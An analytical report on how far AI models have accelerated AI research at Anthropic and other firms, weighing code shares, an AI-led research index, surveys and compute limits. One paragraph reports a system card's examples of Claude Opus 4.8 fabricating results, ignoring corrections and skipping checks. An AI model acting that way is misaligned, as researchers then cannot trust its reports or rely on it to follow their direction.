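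Other figures for Anthropic differ partly because they cover different code. Its leaders have said that AI writes 90 percent or more, including scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's earlier *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote nearer 50 percent of merged lines, but probably closer to 90 percent of all useful code, including scripts that people run once. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in January that the share across the company was "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026).

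Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of speed. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now merge 100 lines, 80 of them written by Claude, with no change in output. Output did rise at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years in which the number had stayed flat.

Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. The same caution applies to counts of commits (saved changes to code). GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about 1 billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is 14 times the pace, but it doesn't mean software was improving 14 times as fast.

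### Research led by AI

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that covers research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person in the loop. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it gets only general instructions and does most of the task itself under a person's supervision. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work is at AL3 or above, and none is at AL5.

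Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its Claude models to make the ratings, so the result depends partly on how well Claude judges its own work.

A rough calculation shows how these shares might translate into speed. Suppose they are shares of the time the work used to take people, so that 26 percent is led by Claude, 64 percent is collaborative and 10 percent is unaffected. If the led work goes ten times as fast and the collaborative work 1.5 times as fast, the whole goes 1.8 times as fast. Cutting the time for the led work to zero would raise this only to 1.9, while doing the collaborative work three times as fast would raise it to 2.9. Further speeding up the collaborative work, which people still direct closely, therefore matters more than further speeding up the work Claude leads.

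Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

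Partial automation can save researchers a lot of time without shortening projects by nearly as much. If a researcher spends ten minutes helping an agent with a task that used to take six hours, the task needs only a thirty-sixth as much human time. But if the agent stops in the evening and waits until morning for those ten minutes, the project may finish no sooner than before.

### Where agents succeed and fail

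AI's largest gains come in work that can be scored automatically. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The code must still pass fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

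In another experiment, Anthropic's agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

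Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a task without such a score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Vincent (2026), in *Autonomous AI research is still far away*, apparently describing the same work, attributes the failures to weak creative problem solving and research judgement. Two case studies are too little evidence for that title, especially when models change every few months, but the contrast with Anthropic's experiment fits the view that people are hardest to replace where someone must decide what counts as a good result.

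Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the person's. It rated the best model's suggestion as better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

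The 64 percent figure comes from moments when people went wrong, which favours the model. In 127 other moments, where the person had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If every choice were one of these two kinds, researchers would have to go wrong more than two-thirds of the time for the model to win more than half of all comparisons. The improvement since November is better evidence than the 64 percent because Anthropic gave each model the same test.

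People are also needed to catch mistakes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety and capability report it published with the model) lists five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. With some overlap, the model fabricated something in two, ignored a correction in three, and skipped a quick check in two. A researcher who can't rely on an agent to make quick checks has to make them or set up another system to do it.

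### The speed of research as a whole

The widely cited fourfold gain comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

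This estimate is also in some tension with the newer index, in which Claude led less than 1 percent of the research in February. If people were still closely directing nearly all of Claude's work a month later, a fourfold gain would mean that directing it took very little of their time.

An earlier survey gives a much lower figure. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* says that 132 engineers and researchers surveyed in August 2025 reported a 50 percent productivity gain. The two surveys asked different questions, so the increase from 1.5 times to 4 times does not reliably measure seven months' progress.

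Outside Anthropic, METR surveyed technical workers about their use of AI in early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that these workers estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The workers had different jobs and tools from Anthropic's researchers, so both surveys could be right, but METR's results are also self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues find the sizes of such estimates hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear.

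Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a different staff survey, about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its small sample, its framing and earlier research showing that such answers are badly calibrated. The review also objects that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

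Anthropic is more modest about its overall pace than its staff are about their own output. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude's coding had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model is not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and does not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, it still reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

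These judgements are hard to check from outside. Anthropic has to compare its actual progress with the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe. Its clearest tests no longer help because the models already score near the maximum.

Public trends in AI capability don't establish how much partial automation has sped up research either. METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2023 than before, but Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code when the faster trend began, so coding agents cannot have caused most of the change.

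Anthropic also tracks its models on its own capability index. The trend line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead, but Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only 1 point above it. Five months of research at double speed would put a model 5.7 points above the line if the benefit appeared at once. A single model can therefore differ from the trend by as much as the effect being measured.

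### Evidence from other software work

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose work MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity at software companies by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

At the top of that range, developers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding activity. This could be because people still had to decide what to build, review the code and approve each release, or because much of the added code was of little use. The download figures don't show which explanation is right, because users have limited time and might not download more software even if it improved.

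Larger surveys of firms find even smaller effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Most of these firms don't resemble an AI laboratory, and many may have hardly used AI. But the survey shows that effects on whole firms can lag far behind what AI can do on particular tasks.

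### What could explain the gap

The work that humans still do could easily explain why research is less than twice as fast when the amount of code produced has risen eightfold. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and is now eight times as fast, while the rest of their work is no faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.8 times.

Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as staff produce more code. The company now has an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. People would still have had to find the rest, but the estimate suggests that they need not do all the review. Some engineers in Anthropic's earlier study worried about losing the skills they need to critique code, which would make the human part of review slower or worse.

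The fourfold gain is harder to reconcile with a human limit. Respondents estimated their total output, so their answers should already account for the time they spent choosing questions and reading results. If the fourfold figure is right and research is less than twice as fast, something outside each researcher's own work must be limiting the speedup. That could still be a human delay, such as waiting for a colleague's approval, or it could be a shortage of chips.

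Anthropic says its staff now generate far more ideas and tools than it has the capacity to pursue. "Capacity" here could mean either human labour or experiment compute. The table shows how much faster research would go with the same experiment compute if σₑ, the elasticity between labour and experiments, were 1, as in Ho and Whitfill's middle case.

| True gain in researchers' output | Research speed, if compute is half of cost | Research speed, if compute is two-thirds of cost |
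|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |

Even a true fourfold gain would only just double the pace in the middle column, and would less than double it in the last one. Scarce experiments alone can therefore explain why Anthropic's research is not yet twice as fast. If σₑ is below 1, the gains would be smaller still. The cost shares of the two Chinese companies discussed earlier are closer to the last column than to the middle one.

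The benefits may also take time to appear. A better training method has to be tested and then used in a training run before it improves a released model. Suppose research at Anthropic doubled in speed in March 2026 and new methods take four months to reach a model. A model finished in August would contain only one month of faster research, which would add about 1.1 points on Anthropic's index, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. This delay is a good reason not to expect much from model scores yet. It is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's statement about research itself, unless the company judges its research speed mainly by the resulting models.

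Some of the extra work is also worth less than the time it would once have taken a person. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But the company had not assigned anyone to spend four years on those errors, which suggests that it did not think the fixes were worth that much time. When coding takes less time, people sensibly do more low-value coding, so both the number of lines and the estimated hours saved exaggerate the benefit. This probably explains much of the difference between the eightfold increase in code and the fourfold increase in reported output. The fourfold estimate is less affected, because the question covered only projects people would have worked on anyway.

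People may overestimate how much AI helps them. The best-known evidence is METR's *Measuring the impact of early-2025 AI on experienced open-source developer productivity* (2025), a trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown no longer applies, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps. The developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers did the same, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. Their error could be larger or smaller, though they have had longer to learn what AI does well.

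These explanations can also work together. If researchers' true gain is 2.7 and compute is half of research cost, the table's formula gives a speed-up of 1.6, in line with Anthropic's description. A human bottleneck could also play a part, but it isn't needed to explain the result. The published figures show that human review limits how fast some code gets merged, but not that researcher time limits how fast AI improves.

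### How to tell the explanations apart

It would be most informative to measure how long research projects spend waiting, and what they wait for. A laboratory could record when each project begins, when its code is ready, when its experiments get chips and finish, when someone acts on the results, and whether the finding holds up and goes into a later model. Anthropic already uses internal work records for its automation index, so much of this information may exist.

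Suppose a project took ten days of coding, five days of experiments and five days of waiting for people to read results and make decisions. AI then takes over the coding and cuts it to one day, while the experiments still take five. If human work is the constraint, the wait for people should stay at five days or grow as more projects compete for their attention. If experiment compute is the constraint, finished code should wait longer and longer for chips.

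The same records would also help test the other explanations. If staff overestimate AI's help, projects will be taking nearly as long as before. If the extra work has little value, the laboratory will finish many more projects but won't have many more confirmed improvements. If the benefits are delayed, confirmed improvements will already be arriving faster, and better models should follow some months later.

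Waiting times can still be misleading. A project may wait for a researcher because nobody thinks it is important, and adding researchers would then not speed up progress. The laboratory would need to combine the records with the random trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose. If human work limits progress, teams that get more researcher time should produce more confirmed improvements, and extra compute should make little difference. If experiments are the scarce input, the results should be reversed.
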